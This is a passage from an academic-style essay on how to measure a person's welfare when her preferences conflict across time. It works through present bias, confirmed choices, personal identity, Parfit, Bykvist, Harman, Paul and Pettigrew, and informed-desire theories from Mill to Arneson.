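Shefrin and Thaler saw that a model of conflict cannot by itself show which side is right. They imagine a man who at three in the afternoon prefers fish for dinner, but who always prefers meat by dinner time. If he shops at three, he should buy fish only if his afternoon preference is the correct one, and the example gives no reason to think it is. They compare him with a man who always orders more than he can finish in restaurants, because he is hungry and the kitchen smells good. This second man would do better to phone in his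 order at three, and he sees his own tendency as a bias. Ana's case is less clear than his, because she will enjoy the film.

One argument for the planner is that people choose to restrict their own later choices. Ferreira cites a 2015 experiment by Augenblick and colleagues in which 59 per cent of participants committed themselves to their original plan for a piece of work when doing so was free. A large minority therefore would not commit even for free. Ericson and Laibson list as open questions why people will usually pay so little for commitment and why so few firms sell it. Even if everyone bought it, this would show only what people want in advance. On Monday, Ana would give up to 1 unit to commit herself to the exercises, but on Tuesday she would give up to 2 to be released from that commitment.

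Ana's regret on Wednesday that she didn't exercise is evidence that she values a better knee, but it doesn't establish that the planner was right to think the exercises worth the effort, because by then the effort would be in the past. She would be just as glad of an 8-unit gain if the exercises had involved a 20-unit loss the night before, even though they would then not have been worth doing on anyone's reckoning. Mitrouchev and Buonomo quote a related remark by Cass Sunstein that what doers do may be among the best experiences of their lives, even if they would have chosen differently beforehand and regret it later.

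Bernheim and Rangel set out arguments for and against the view that distance from temptation improves judgement. Someone who chooses in advance is free of the impulses that lead to lapses of self-control. But people may fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them, and think about it too abstractly from a distance. They argue that choices alone cannot settle the matter.

Even if distance does help, the earliest self is not always the sensible one. Rasmusen imagines a person who commits himself to climbing Everest without oxygen next year so that he can boast about it at a party tonight. Suppose Ana can impress her physiotherapist on Monday by promising a session so hard that she will lose 5 units on Tuesday, with no benefit to her knee. If his admiration is worth 3 units to her on Monday, Monday's Ana values the promise at 3 − 0.5 × 5 = +0.5. With *β* set to 1, it is worth 3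 − 5 = −2. Monday's Ana is the one with the present bias here, so a defender of the planner should defend the long-run weights rather than the earliest self.

One point in favour of these weights is that Ana trades days off one for one whenever they are all still ahead. Even on Tuesday evening, with the film already playing, she would plan to exercise next Tuesday. So each of her selves accepts the planner's weights except when she has to make the sacrifice right away. Similarly, Read and van Leeuwen's smokers sincerely want to quit, but only after their current cigarette. However, accepting the planner's weights requires no sacrifice at any other time. Flatmates may all agree that whoever is at home on Saturday should clean the bathroom, but we learn little from their agreement about how unpleasant the job is.

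How much the agreement should count may depend on whether Ana's selves have the facts right. If Monday's Ana had put the burden of the exercises at 3 when it was really 6, Tuesday's Ana would have a good reason to ignore her. In the example, they agree on the 6 and the 8 and differ only over whether the present deserves double weight. Anyone who sides with the planner has to say that a taste for the present is illegitimate, which Rasmusen calls uncomfortable for an economist. Some critics go further and object that the approach assumes a rational agent hidden inside each person. Ericson and Laibson leave the choice of welfare criterion as another open question.

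### Asking Ana again

Ferreira proposes that economists let the person decide which of her choices to trust. When they assess her welfare, they should ask whether she would want herself to make the same choice again in the same situation. If she would, she *confirms* the choice, and only confirmed choices count as evidence of what is good for her.

The question is what she would want herself to choose, which may differ from what she expects to choose. Ferreira draws on a 2012 survey in which Benjamin and colleagues gave 929 people hypothetical decisions, such as whether to take a job that allowed more sleep or one that paid more. Participants said which option they thought they would choose and which they would want themselves to choose. The two answers differed 28 per cent of the time.

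Suppose someone puts Ferreira's question to Ana on Thursday. She might say she would want herself to choose the exercises again but not the film, in which case the exercises were better for her by her judgement on Thursday. Or she might say that the film was very good and she would watch it again. A rule that trusted only careful, deliberate choices would probably discard Tuesday's choice whichever answer she gave.

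Ferreira gives several examples to show that deliberation is the wrong test. Norah thinks carefully before buying standard travel insurance and afterwards wishes she had bought the premium cover. People would also happily stand by many habits they never deliberated about. Norah used to order pork chops at her local restaurant, until she came to object to animal suffering and switched to the vegetarian roast. She would not want her old orders to count, but under the unambiguous-choice criterion they prevent the roast from ever ranking above the pork.

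Ana's answer may depend on when someone asks. In another of Ferreira's examples, Norah loves a theatre matinee one Wednesday. The next Wednesday she is hungover and says she would not want to go again. A friend who took this as her settled view might not invite her the week after, when she would love to go. Ferreira replies that a confirmed choice is evidence of a person's welfare at the time of asking, and that an observer interested in next week should ask about next week. But if someone asks Ana on Wednesday morning, when the effort is over and her knee hurts, her answer will have the same defect as her regret.

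Sometimes the method gives no ranking. If Norah smokes every day but says she would like to quit, all her choices conflict with what she says she wants. Ferreira leaves open whether smoking or quitting is better for her, and suggests that a government could keep smoking legal while offering free consultations to smokers who want to stop.

People may also answer carelessly, dishonestly or without knowing the facts. Ferreira would therefore ask them under favourable conditions, giving them information and impartial advice, presenting the question in several ways, and reminding them of later consequences. This makes the answers more reliable but brings the proposal closer to an informed-preference standard. An interviewer who gives Ana information has to decide whether to mention the brace. Ferreira's method still differs from the idealised standards because it uses the real Ana's answer about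 choices she has actually faced. Ferreira presents it as a fallible guide to welfare, not a theory of what welfare is.

### Is it the same Ana?

Several of these criteria treat Ana's selves as if they were different people. Mitrouchev and Buonomo argue that economists should first ask what makes someone who exists at one time the same individual as someone who exists at another, which philosophers call the problem of personal persistence. They think that without an answer, rules about which self has authority lack a foundation. If 10-year-old John and 40-year-old John were two individuals, it would be unclear why the preferences of one should settle what is good for the other.

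They consider four answers to what makes someone the same person over time. It might be psychological links such as memories and intentions, the same living body, a story she can tell that makes sense of her life as a whole, or her place in a society. They set aside what the bodily answer would imply for welfare, but argue that each of the others would support a different kind of rule. In their example, John wants an academic career but later wants to leave it and travel the world. If psychological links make him one person, and these include rational preferences, there might be grounds for calling his resignation a mistake. If a story makes him one person, the career might have been better for him when he wanted it, and travelling better for him later.

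They also find problems with the answers. If surgeons moved John's cerebrum, with all his memories and character, into another body, the bodily view would imply that John stayed behind, which most people find hard to believe. The view based on stories seems to require a person who already persists to tell the story. Philosophers have not reached a consensus, and Mitrouchev and Buonomo conclude that the idea of a unified self is no less problematic than that of multiple selves.

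In Ana's case, all four views probably agree. From Monday to Wednesday she has the same memories and the same body, and nothing interrupts her life story or changes her place in society. This makes the compensation test look odd, because the woman who exercises on Tuesday is the one whose knee feels better on Wednesday, so nobody else needs to compensate her. It also gives some support to counting the 6 and the 8 as a loss and a gain within one life, but it doesn't show that they deserve equal weight, since the same person can care more about this evening than about tomorrow. The psychological view doesn't favour the planner either, because Ana's desire to watch the film is as much part of her psychology as her plan to exercise.

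Facts about persistence are more likely to matter over decades, as memories fade and characters change. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a way to weight a person's past, present and future selves in such long-term decisions.

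## When preferences change over a lifetime

Derek Parfit (1984) recalls in *Reasons and Persons* that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted more than anything to be a poet. He later lost the wish completely, though he never decided that poetry was any less worthwhile. Ana favours the exercises again as soon as the effort is a few days off, but Parfit's wish to write poems would not return however far off the writing was. Setting *β* to 1 doesn't resolve the conflict between the younger and older Parfit, because they care about different things rather than disagreeing about how much weight the present should get.

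### Wishes a person no longer has

Many old wishes can be ignored because they were conditional. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants this only if she still feels like it then. But Parfit once wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it, knowing that other careers might tempt him. So if a person's good is the fulfilment of his desires throughout his life, the older Parfit has a strong reason to write poems that he has no desire to write. Parfit expects most people to find this hard to believe.

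Heathwood's theory avoids the problem because it counts a desire only if the person still has it when he gets what he wanted. But another of Parfit's examples makes this condition look too strict. A man works for fifty years to save Venice, and after his death a flood destroys the city. Parfit thinks it is defensible to claim that the man's life went less well than people had believed, since his life's work was in vain. On Heathwood's theory, the flood doesn't affect how well his life went, because he no longer had any desires when it happened.

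Now suppose the man is still alive but has a new passion and no longer cares about Venice. If old desires count, and count for more the longer he had them, it may be worse for him to stop paying into the Venice fund, even though he will never again want to pay.

One reply is that people can ignore desires based on ideals they have since rejected. Parfit finds this plausible but points out that it applies to the future as well. In an example he borrows from Thomas Nagel, a young man values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If he thinks those later values are worthless, he can hardly be irrational for refusing to give them equal weight now. The reply also doesn't cover Parfit's own case, since he never rejected poetry. Parfit is arguing against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to every part of his life. Anyone who ignores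 past desires simply because they are past has given up this neutrality and needs another reason to count future desires.

This argument is mainly about what people have reason to do, and it is less persuasive about welfare. The young man may be entitled to despise his future values, but if he acts on his contempt, he could still be miserable at fifty. The philosopher Marina Moreno uses Nagel's example to ask how well off such a person is at each time. If he lives adventurously in his youth and quietly in old age, he always has the life he wants at the time. But each of his selves would disapprove of how the other lives, and welfare theorists have to decide whether that disapproval makes either self worse off.

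### Adding up desires or judging whole lives

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), divides desire theories into two types. Summative theories add up the satisfaction of all a person's desires. Global theories count only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole.

Summative and global theories differ on Parfit's example, in which he addicts people to a drug and then supplies it for free. He supposes that the addict would always regret being addicted, but that the regret would be weaker than each morning's craving. A summative theory therefore implies that Parfit does people a favour by addicting them. Ignoring any desire that the person would rather not have would avoid this result, but it would also imply that terrible pain isn't bad for the person suffering it, because she would rather not have her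 desperate desire for it to stop. Global theories avoid both results. The addict would prefer a life without the drug, both before and after the first injection, and he has already taken the cravings into account in forming that preference.

Parfit's other example is a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life that is always barely worth living. Each day of the endless life satisfies a few small desires, so on a summative theory its total must eventually be greater, making it the better life. Parfit thinks he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he led.

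In both examples the global preference stays the same however the person's life turns out. When a change of values alters the global preference too, a global theory needs a rule for which version counts. Parfit discusses a small case of this kind, in which he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and will afterwards be glad of whichever he chose. If only his actual preference counted, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He concludes that we must also count the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently, and compare their strength. If he would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone out, reading the play gives him a better evening.

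### Choices that change the chooser

Krister Bykvist has a case in which people regret whatever they choose. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006), someone is considering marriage and knows that, if he marries, he will prefer being unmarried, and that if he stays unmarried, he will prefer being married. Suppose that he would feel as follows about the two lives:

| | His rating of married life | His rating of single life |
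|---|---|---|
| If he marries | 4 | 7 |
| If he stays single | 8 | 5 |

If he tries to follow the preferences he will end up with, he can never settle on a choice. Bykvist answers that each life should be judged only by how he would feel about it while leading it. Only the 4 and the 5 then matter, so he should stay single. He will still wish he were married, but the 5 already includes any effect of that wish on how he feels about single life.

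Bykvist's rule has more trouble with choices that replace what a person cares about. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a happy person with a fulfilling life who is offered a pill. Taking it would make them abandon their career, goals and loved ones, but feel better about life from then on. If all that counts is how people feel about the life they are leading, this person should take the pill. The essay argues that taking it could be worse for someone who would rather honour the attachments they have. A defender of the pill can answer that people are sometimes wrong about what is good for them, but the person refusing it need not be wrong. They may accept every prediction about their future contentment and still think it would not make up for losing the people they love.

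### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often settle a decision by imagining how they will feel about it afterwards. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (Harman 2009) describes Harman's choice between working on the paper and seeing a film. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day if she did. This reasoning seems good, but it could also lead a fourteen-year-old to have a baby when she would do much better to wait. If she has the child, she will love it and be glad that it exists.

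She would also be glad if she waited, because she would later love a different child. The reasoning therefore supports both options, so something is wrong with it. Harman also rejects the view that either choice is reasonable since the girl will be happy with whichever she makes. The girl's life will go so much better if she waits that it would be unreasonable not to, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see this.

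Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, if a person reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will be no worse informed and no worse a judge by then, she should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is attractive because beliefs aim at the truth, which doesn't change. But what people can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love, and that changes. Once the child exists, the mother can reasonably be glad she had it while admitting that things would have gone better for her if she had waited. Before she conceives, there is no child to love, so she has no such reason to want it.

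Harman applies the same reasoning to parents deciding whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. If the parents refuse, they may come to love an adult whose character has been shaped by deafness, and be glad of their decision. Harman thinks their gladness would be reasonable, but that it gives them no reason to refuse. She also thinks they should choose the implant, but this depends on her view that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which she acknowledges is controversial.

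When Harman finishes her paper, her gladness is a sign that working was the better choice. But the young mother's gladness is mostly about her child, just as Parfit's traveller wanted something good to happen to the stranger, not to himself. If the mother's feelings about her life include all her gladness that the child exists, Bykvist's rule will overestimate how well her life is going for her.

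### Experiences that nobody can imagine in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are transformative. People cannot know what such an experience is like until they have had it, and it may also change what they care about. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. If Paul is right, a childless woman cannot work out how good parenthood would be for her by imagining it, so she cannot choose in the usual way, by comparing the values of her options.

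This is a serious problem for the modest form of idealisation, which counts only preferences that the actual person is able to form. The woman can learn what childcare costs and how much sleep new parents get. If Paul is right, she cannot learn what loving her own child would be like except by having one, and by then her values may have changed. If she then prefers being a parent, it is hard to tell how much of that preference comes from what she has learned and how much from the change in her values. The case of Elster's farm labourer raised the same difficulty, since he might have come to prefer the city simply by getting used to it.

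Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that pregnancy and parenthood are impossible to imagine beforehand. Even if they were, she argues, a woman could choose rationally by relying on what others tell her about the value of these experiences, as people often do with unfamiliar food. But Harman's earlier argument gives a reason to doubt what parents report. They are glad their children exist, and they may not realise that this gladness would be reasonable even if having children had made their own lives worse. A woman who wants to know how parenthood would affect her welfare may learn more by asking parents about their friendships and evenings than by asking whether they are glad they had children.

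### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes how he struggled for over a decade with the decision whether to adopt a child. He knew that he valued time with his friends. He had also seen that some people who become parents start to value time with their child more than time with friends, and he expected that this might happen to him. His solution is to treat a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, and to decide on behalf of the group. If she knows how an option will turn out, its value is

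*V* = *α*₁*U*₁ + *α*₂*U*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*U*ₙ

Each *U* is the utility one of her selves assigns to the outcome, meaning how strongly that self wants it. Each *α* is the weight given to that self, and the weights add up to 1. If she is unsure how things will turn out, she calculates *V* for each possible outcome and averages the results using her current probabilities.

Suppose Ana, at thirty, can either tour with a theatre company or teach drama near her home. She loves travelling, but she expects that she will later care more about a settled life, whichever job she takes.

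| | Present Ana | Later Ana | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: touring | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7.6 |
| B: teaching | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 7.2 |

With equal weights, Ana should teach. If her present self gets a weight of 0.6 and her later self 0.4, she should tour. The result switches when the present self's weight passes 5/9, or about 0.56.

In Pettigrew's main example, the choice also affects which later self will exist. Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She now rates the police job 3 and the conservation job 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will rate her job 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values will stay the same and she will still rate it 5. Pettigrew leaves her past selves out of the calculation. If her present self has weight *α*, the police job is worth 3*α* + 10(1 − *α*) and the conservation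 job 5. She should therefore join the police if *α* is less than 5/7.

The police officer she might become would give the conservation job only 1, but Pettigrew's rule, like Bykvist's, ignores this figure because that police officer will not exist if Aneri takes the conservation job. The 10 seems too high, though, because in the story police work would suit the later Aneri only very slightly better than conservation work suits her now. If the figure were 5.5, she should join the police only if her present self had a weight below 0.2.

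Requiring the weights to add up to 1 also stops Ana from making an option look better just by planning it earlier, because an extra self gets weight only if other selves lose some.

### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew argues that even past selves can deserve some weight. In his example, Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music, and gave up time with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago her values flipped, and she now wants to study physics. She then receives a place at university and an invitation to join a band on the same day. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her granddaughter and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let this hope tip the balance, and Pettigrew thinks Blandine may similarly give some weight to the past selves whose hard work won her the university place.

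Roshni's grandmother, however, still had her hopes when she died, while Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that if Blandine is a series of selves, her past selves never abandoned anything, because they still wanted to be musicians when they ceased to exist. This reply works only if a person is a series of selves, and Mitrouchev and Buonomo found that philosophers have not agreed on what a person is.

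Pettigrew then argues that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices have a duty to give some weight to the preferences of those who made them, including their own past selves. Robert Nozick rejected duties of this kind, arguing that nobody can throw a book into your house and then demand payment for it. Pettigrew answers that nearly every political system short of anarchism enforces some duties to others. But even if Blandine does owe something to her past selves, this doesn't show that joining the band would be good for her, just as people can owe their parents a visit that they won't enjoy.

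Pettigrew's rule is a guide to choice, whereas a standard of welfare measures how good each option is for a person. Suppose that Ana, deciding between touring and teaching, can rationally give her present self any weight between 0.5 and 0.6. Then either job is a rational choice, but it would be odd to conclude that touring becomes better for her when she picks 0.6. The weights would be one more present preference, so the multiple-self standard would depend on the present-preference standard. To use the rule as a measure of welfare, a theorist needs weights that don't depend on Ana's wishes. Equal weights for equal periods of her life are the natural candidate, but the young man in Nagel's example would reject them, and so might Ana.

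### Can different selves share a scale?

The calculation also assumes that a 4 from the later Ana means the same as a 4 from the present one. If all the later Ana's figures were halved, to 2 for touring and 4.5 for teaching, equal weights would favour touring by 6 to 5.25. She would still rank the jobs the same way, so nobody could tell from her choices which figures were right.

Pettigrew measures how strongly one self wants things by the risks that self would take to get them. This gives each self a scale, but the scales may have different zeros and units, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. One way to align them is to set every self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible ways for life to go. Each new horror becomes the 0 and raises the value of every other outcome except the best, so a lemon ice cream would become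 more valuable to Michael just because he had imagined something worse.

Another idea is to look for something that both selves value equally. Aneri might say that joining the police has not changed how much she values chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Pettigrew thinks this works less well than it seems, because a utility measures the value of a complete outcome. Every complete outcome in which she eats ice cream also includes her career, which she now values differently.

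His own solution compares differences in value. After joining the police, Aneri might judge that life as a police officer with chocolate ice cream has risen in value for her by exactly the difference she used to see between chocolate and vanilla. Two such judgements are enough to put both selves on one scale. Some people can plausibly make them by looking back, but Aneri has to make them before she takes the job. If police work is as transformative as Paul thinks parenthood is, she cannot yet know how much she will value it.

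### Good from one time and bad from another

The changes of value discussed so far have mostly been innocent. The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo considers transformative experiences that leave people with adaptive preferences, like those of Elster's fox. She argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from the perspective of one time and bad for her from the perspective of another.

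Suppose a girl leaves school at twelve because her village expects it. By forty she takes pride in running a household and in her standing among her neighbours, and she has no interest in the life of study she might have had. Given the person she has become, her present life may suit her far better than a place at a university would. But at twelve she could still have become a woman who loved studying, and staying at school may have been much better for her. Terlazzo thinks both claims can be true on several leading theories of welfare, including theories that appeal to an ideal advisor.

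The two judgements do not seem to conflict, because they compare different things. The judgement at forty concerns which life is best for a woman with these tastes, while the one at twelve concerns which tastes to acquire. But Terlazzo's conclusion does not require a contradiction. An observer who asks what is good for this woman still has to specify a time.

Bykvist's rule would favour staying at school only if the woman would have felt better about her life with an education than she actually does. If she is very contented, the rule implies that leaving school at twelve was good for her, which is the result that made adaptive preferences a problem. Terlazzo can accept that the woman's contentment is real and that her household life is now good for her, while denying that this justifies taking her out of school. On this view, her neighbours could consistently let her live as she likes while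 insisting that her daughter stay in school.

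## How the idealised self is specified

Whether an ideal advisor would have kept the girl in school depends on what the advisor knows and on whether the advice is for her at twelve or at forty. Philosophers began to specify such conditions in the nineteenth century, long before the term "ideal advisor" was in use.

### From Mill's judges to Harsanyi's true preferences

John Stuart Mill wanted to rank pleasures by quality as well as quantity. To compare two pleasures, he proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to, that pleasure is more valuable. If they disagree, the majority decides.

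In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper describes two readings of Mill's test for higher pleasures. On the "democratic" reading, a pleasure counts as higher because the informed majority chooses it. On the "elite" reading, the judges' experience helps them recognise a pleasure that was already higher. In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, Sobel (1998) thinks Mill's words settle the matter, since Mill introduces the test to answer what *makes* one pleasure more valuable than another.

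Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), replaced the panel of judges with the person concerned. He considered defining someone's good on the whole as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to them and imagined them fully. This definition excludes things that people want only because they don't foresee how disappointing they will be. Sidgwick was not satisfied with it, because he thought that when people call something good for them, they also mean that they rationally ought to pursue it, and the definition leaves this out.

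In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life. For Rawls, a person who deliberates rationally reviews all the relevant facts, considers what it would be like to carry out each plan, and chooses the one that best fulfils her more fundamental desires. He added that reflection takes time, so people should stop when more of it is no longer worth the trouble. Someone who has chosen this carefully has nothing to reproach herself with if things go badly, even if a different plan would have been better for her.

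Harsanyi's "true preferences" are those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy and malice, when adding up people's preferences to decide what society should do.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

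None of these formulas explains how learning a fact is supposed to change a desire. Richard Brandt looked for the mechanism in experimental psychology, and in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett points out in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is misleading, because Brandt kept only those parts of therapy that confront a person with facts and logic.

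One mistake Brandt wanted to correct is generalising from an untypical example. Piper illustrates it with someone who was once bitten by a dog and assumes that all dogs are apt to bite. Brandt's test is meant for intrinsic desires and aversions, so this man would first put any thought of consequences out of his mind. If he still recoils from dogs, his aversion is intrinsic. He would then collect the relevant facts, such as that most dogs never hurt anyone. He would repeatedly bring these facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment, perhaps when a friendly dog approaches. Brandt's definition sets no number of repetitions. The aversion is irrational if it would fade under this treatment and rational if it would survive. Any new desire that the treatment would produce, such as a wish for a dog of his own, is also rational.

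Brandt's process excludes rewards, punishments, value-laden language and the influence of anyone with prestige, because they might bring in values from outside. It even excludes artificially induced relaxation.

The procedure relies on a theory of how people learn desires. If something neutral often comes with something pleasant, people start to want the neutral thing too. They can unlearn the desire if the neutral thing starts to come with something unpleasant or stops coming with the pleasant thing. They can also unlearn it by reminding themselves how the thing they want differs from the things they have confused it with. According to Piper, this last method matters most to Brandt's argument, and it is the one the man uses when he tells himself that this dog is not the one that bit him.

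Besides overgeneralised desires, Brandt expected three other kinds of desire to fade. Some rest on false beliefs, such as a wish to become a stockbroker to please parents who would rather see their child happy. Others come from advertising or the surrounding culture rather than from experience, as when people despise a low-prestige job they might enjoy. Early deprivation exaggerates the rest, such as a drive to get rich that began in a poor childhood. Piper doubts that these would all fade, because thinking about a poor childhood may make a rich man prouder of his money and keener to have more.

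Brandt has to call a desire rational if it doesn't fade under reflection on the facts. Sennett gives the example of an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends and still cannot control his drinking. If no amount of reflection on these facts weakens his craving, it passes the test. Brandt accepted that some desires learned firmly in childhood would also pass. Sennett suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that facts neither weaken nor strengthen. This describes the alcoholic better, but a theory of welfare would still have to settle whether getting a drink is good for him.

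Brandt was more worried that the test might count too many desires as irrational. People learn most of their likes by association. A man may love Christmas carols because they used to come with presents, and if he kept reminding himself that a carol is not a present, he might love them less. In a passage that Piper quotes, Brandt warns that too broad a version of the test would make it irrational to like carols, feel affection for one's mother or even desire one's own happiness.

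### Lonnie and his advisor

Whereas Brandt asks what a person would want after the treatment, Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk would upset his stomach and make the dehydration worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and ease his homesickness. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in working out how to get what he wants. Lonnie-Plus considers what he would want to seek if he were about to be in Lonnie's place, and he chooses clear fluids.

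For the choice of drink, Brandt's question would probably do just as well, since Lonnie would want water if he learned that he was dehydrated. The difference appears when knowing the facts changes what a person needs. Lonnie would benefit from asking a pharmacist what is wrong with him, but Lonnie-Plus has no use for a pharmacist because, as Railton notes, he already knows everything. If Lonnie's good were whatever Lonnie-Plus wanted for himself, advice and learning would be worthless to Lonnie, who needs both. But Lonnie-Plus can still want Lonnie to go to the pharmacist.

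Knowledge can also change a person's tastes. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a labourer with little education whose informed self has studied mathematics and come to love proving theorems. The informed self's wish to tackle a hard problem is little evidence of what would make the labourer's life go well. Similarly, an informed self with a trained palate may want expensive wine that the actual person wouldn't enjoy enough to justify the price.

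Railton thinks facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make clear fluids good for him. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend the fluids, but Lonnie-Plus's wishes don't make them good for Lonnie. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to someone who knows all the physics of a piece of uranium and puts the chance of a certain rate of decay at one in five. The expert gives that figure because it is the actual chance, and giving it has no effect on the uranium. This view also lets Railton explain why Tad, a traveller in the same condition who wants clear fluids, perks up after drinking them while Lonnie stays listless, since Tad's wants happened to match his interests.

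Railton admits that idealising a person may change what it is supposed to measure. Lonnie's idealised self, Lonnie-Plus, may not be able to set his own desires aside completely when he thinks about Lonnie. Other philosophers doubt that one mind could hold all the knowledge an idealised self is supposed to have.

### Where the formulations differ

Richard Arneson's 1990 version combines several of these conditions. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, describes it as equating welfare with the satisfaction of ideally rational, self-regarding preferences. These are the preferences a person would have on her own behalf after deliberating for as long as necessary, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood, and without errors of reasoning.

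| | Information | State of mind and reasoning | Desires left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Experience of both pleasures | Able to enjoy both | Those due to moral obligation |
| Sidgwick | All consequences of every option | Imagines them fully | None |
| Rawls | All relevant facts | Reflects carefully on whole plans | None |
| Harsanyi | All relevant facts | Greatest care, best state of mind for choosing | Antisocial ones, when adding up for society |
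| Brandt | All available relevant facts | Pictures them vividly and repeatedly | Those that would not survive |
| Railton | Everything about the person and the situation | Vivid awareness, no errors about means | None, even if repulsive |
| Arneson | Full pertinent information | Calm, clear, no errors | Those not on the person's own behalf |

Brandt's "available" information is what scientists of the day know or could find out. If no doctor yet understood Lonnie's illness, his craving for milk might pass Brandt's test, though Lonnie-Plus would still reject the milk. Brandt also had a weaker standard, which Piper calls subjective rationality. It uses only beliefs supported by the evidence a person already has. People often can't feel that they are dehydrated, so Lonnie's craving might pass this weaker test even today.

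Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton all require the idealised self to imagine the facts vividly, because people can know that something is harmful without being moved by it. But vividness can also distort preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines someone who would stop wanting to eat with friends if he vividly pictured what was going on inside their bodies, even though he would have learned nothing that makes dinner with them worse for him.

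Requiring the idealised self to have consistent preferences does not always determine what those preferences are. Someone who prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake and cake to ice cream can become consistent by reversing any one of these preferences, but her favourite then depends on which one she reverses. It is ice cream if she reverses her preference for cake over ice cream, cake if she reverses her preference for pie over cake, and pie if she reverses her preference for ice cream over pie.

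Arneson requires a calm mood, whereas Brandt excludes artificially induced relaxation. The difference could matter in Ana's case, because a calm Ana, thinking about her knee with the television off, may well side with Monday's plan. If so, a theorist who requires calm has already largely decided in the planner's favour.

Rules for excluding desires serve different purposes. Harsanyi removed malicious preferences because he didn't think society should help people satisfy them. His reason doesn't show that satisfying them is never good for the malicious person. Railton prefers to call such desires immoral, and warns against wishful thinking about what some people may need to flourish.

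Arneson's restriction to self-regarding preferences is meant to exclude wishes like that of Parfit's traveller, who wanted a stranger to be cured. Sobel gives the example of someone who would choose saving 10,000 acres of rainforest over an important boost to her career, and argues that all existing attempts to say which informed preferences belong to a person's own good fail. An ideal advisor doesn't solve the problem, because Lonnie-Plus might care enough about rainforests to want Lonnie to sacrifice his career for one.

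Arneson's conditions also leave open when the person should deliberate. Voorhoeve describes Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and acquire a banker's tastes. As an artist, he rates the banker's life at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but once he was living it, he might rate it at 1. Both ratings could come from calm, informed and faultless deliberation, so idealising Paul's preferences leaves him with the same conflict between selves.

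### Improving the procedure or fixing the answer

In *How to be a Subjectivist*, Sobel (2017) distinguishes procedural conditions from substantive ones. A substantive condition requires people to want what is worth wanting, whatever their own attitudes. A procedural condition improves how they form their preferences, for instance by making their expectations accurate, without ruling out any object in advance. Arneson wanted only procedural conditions. He compared the good to an empty basket that each person fills according to her own considered evaluations.

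Sobel observes, however, that a theory counting only the desires people have on Tuesdays, or while wearing a hat, would also rule out no object. He therefore adds that the procedure must plausibly reveal what the person really cares about. Accurate information about the options seems to do this, because someone who wants a thing only under a false description may not care about the thing itself.

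Brandt tried hard to keep values out of his procedure, but Piper finds that it still favours thinking over intuition and self-scrutiny over spontaneity. Piper considers this harmless because all rational discussion depends on similar assumptions. It may be less harmless to someone who loves acting on impulse, since they might lose that love after reflecting on it repeatedly.

Other conditions look procedural but can be used to settle the answer in advance. Mill's judges must be able to enjoy both pleasures, and he suggested that people who give up the nobler pleasures for lower ones have lost their capacity for the nobler kind. If this is said of everyone who prefers the lower pleasure, no competent judge can ever prefer it. The word "informed" can be stretched in the same way. Suppose a man knows every fact about friendship, including how it feels, and still doesn't want friends. A theorist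 who replies that he can't have fully understood what friendship is worth has already put friendship on an objective list.

Purely procedural conditions leave some very odd preferences in place. Rawls's grass-counter may know exactly what he is missing and still prefer to count grass. Sobel mentions a harsher case from Gibbard, in which a person with anorexia has perfectly coherent preferences but cannot bear to be plump enough to stay alive. Preference theorists can argue that real people with anorexia are rarely so coherent or well informed. If they add a condition that nobody's idealised self may prefer to starve, they are no longer relying only on what the person wants.

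### What an advisor could reasonably want

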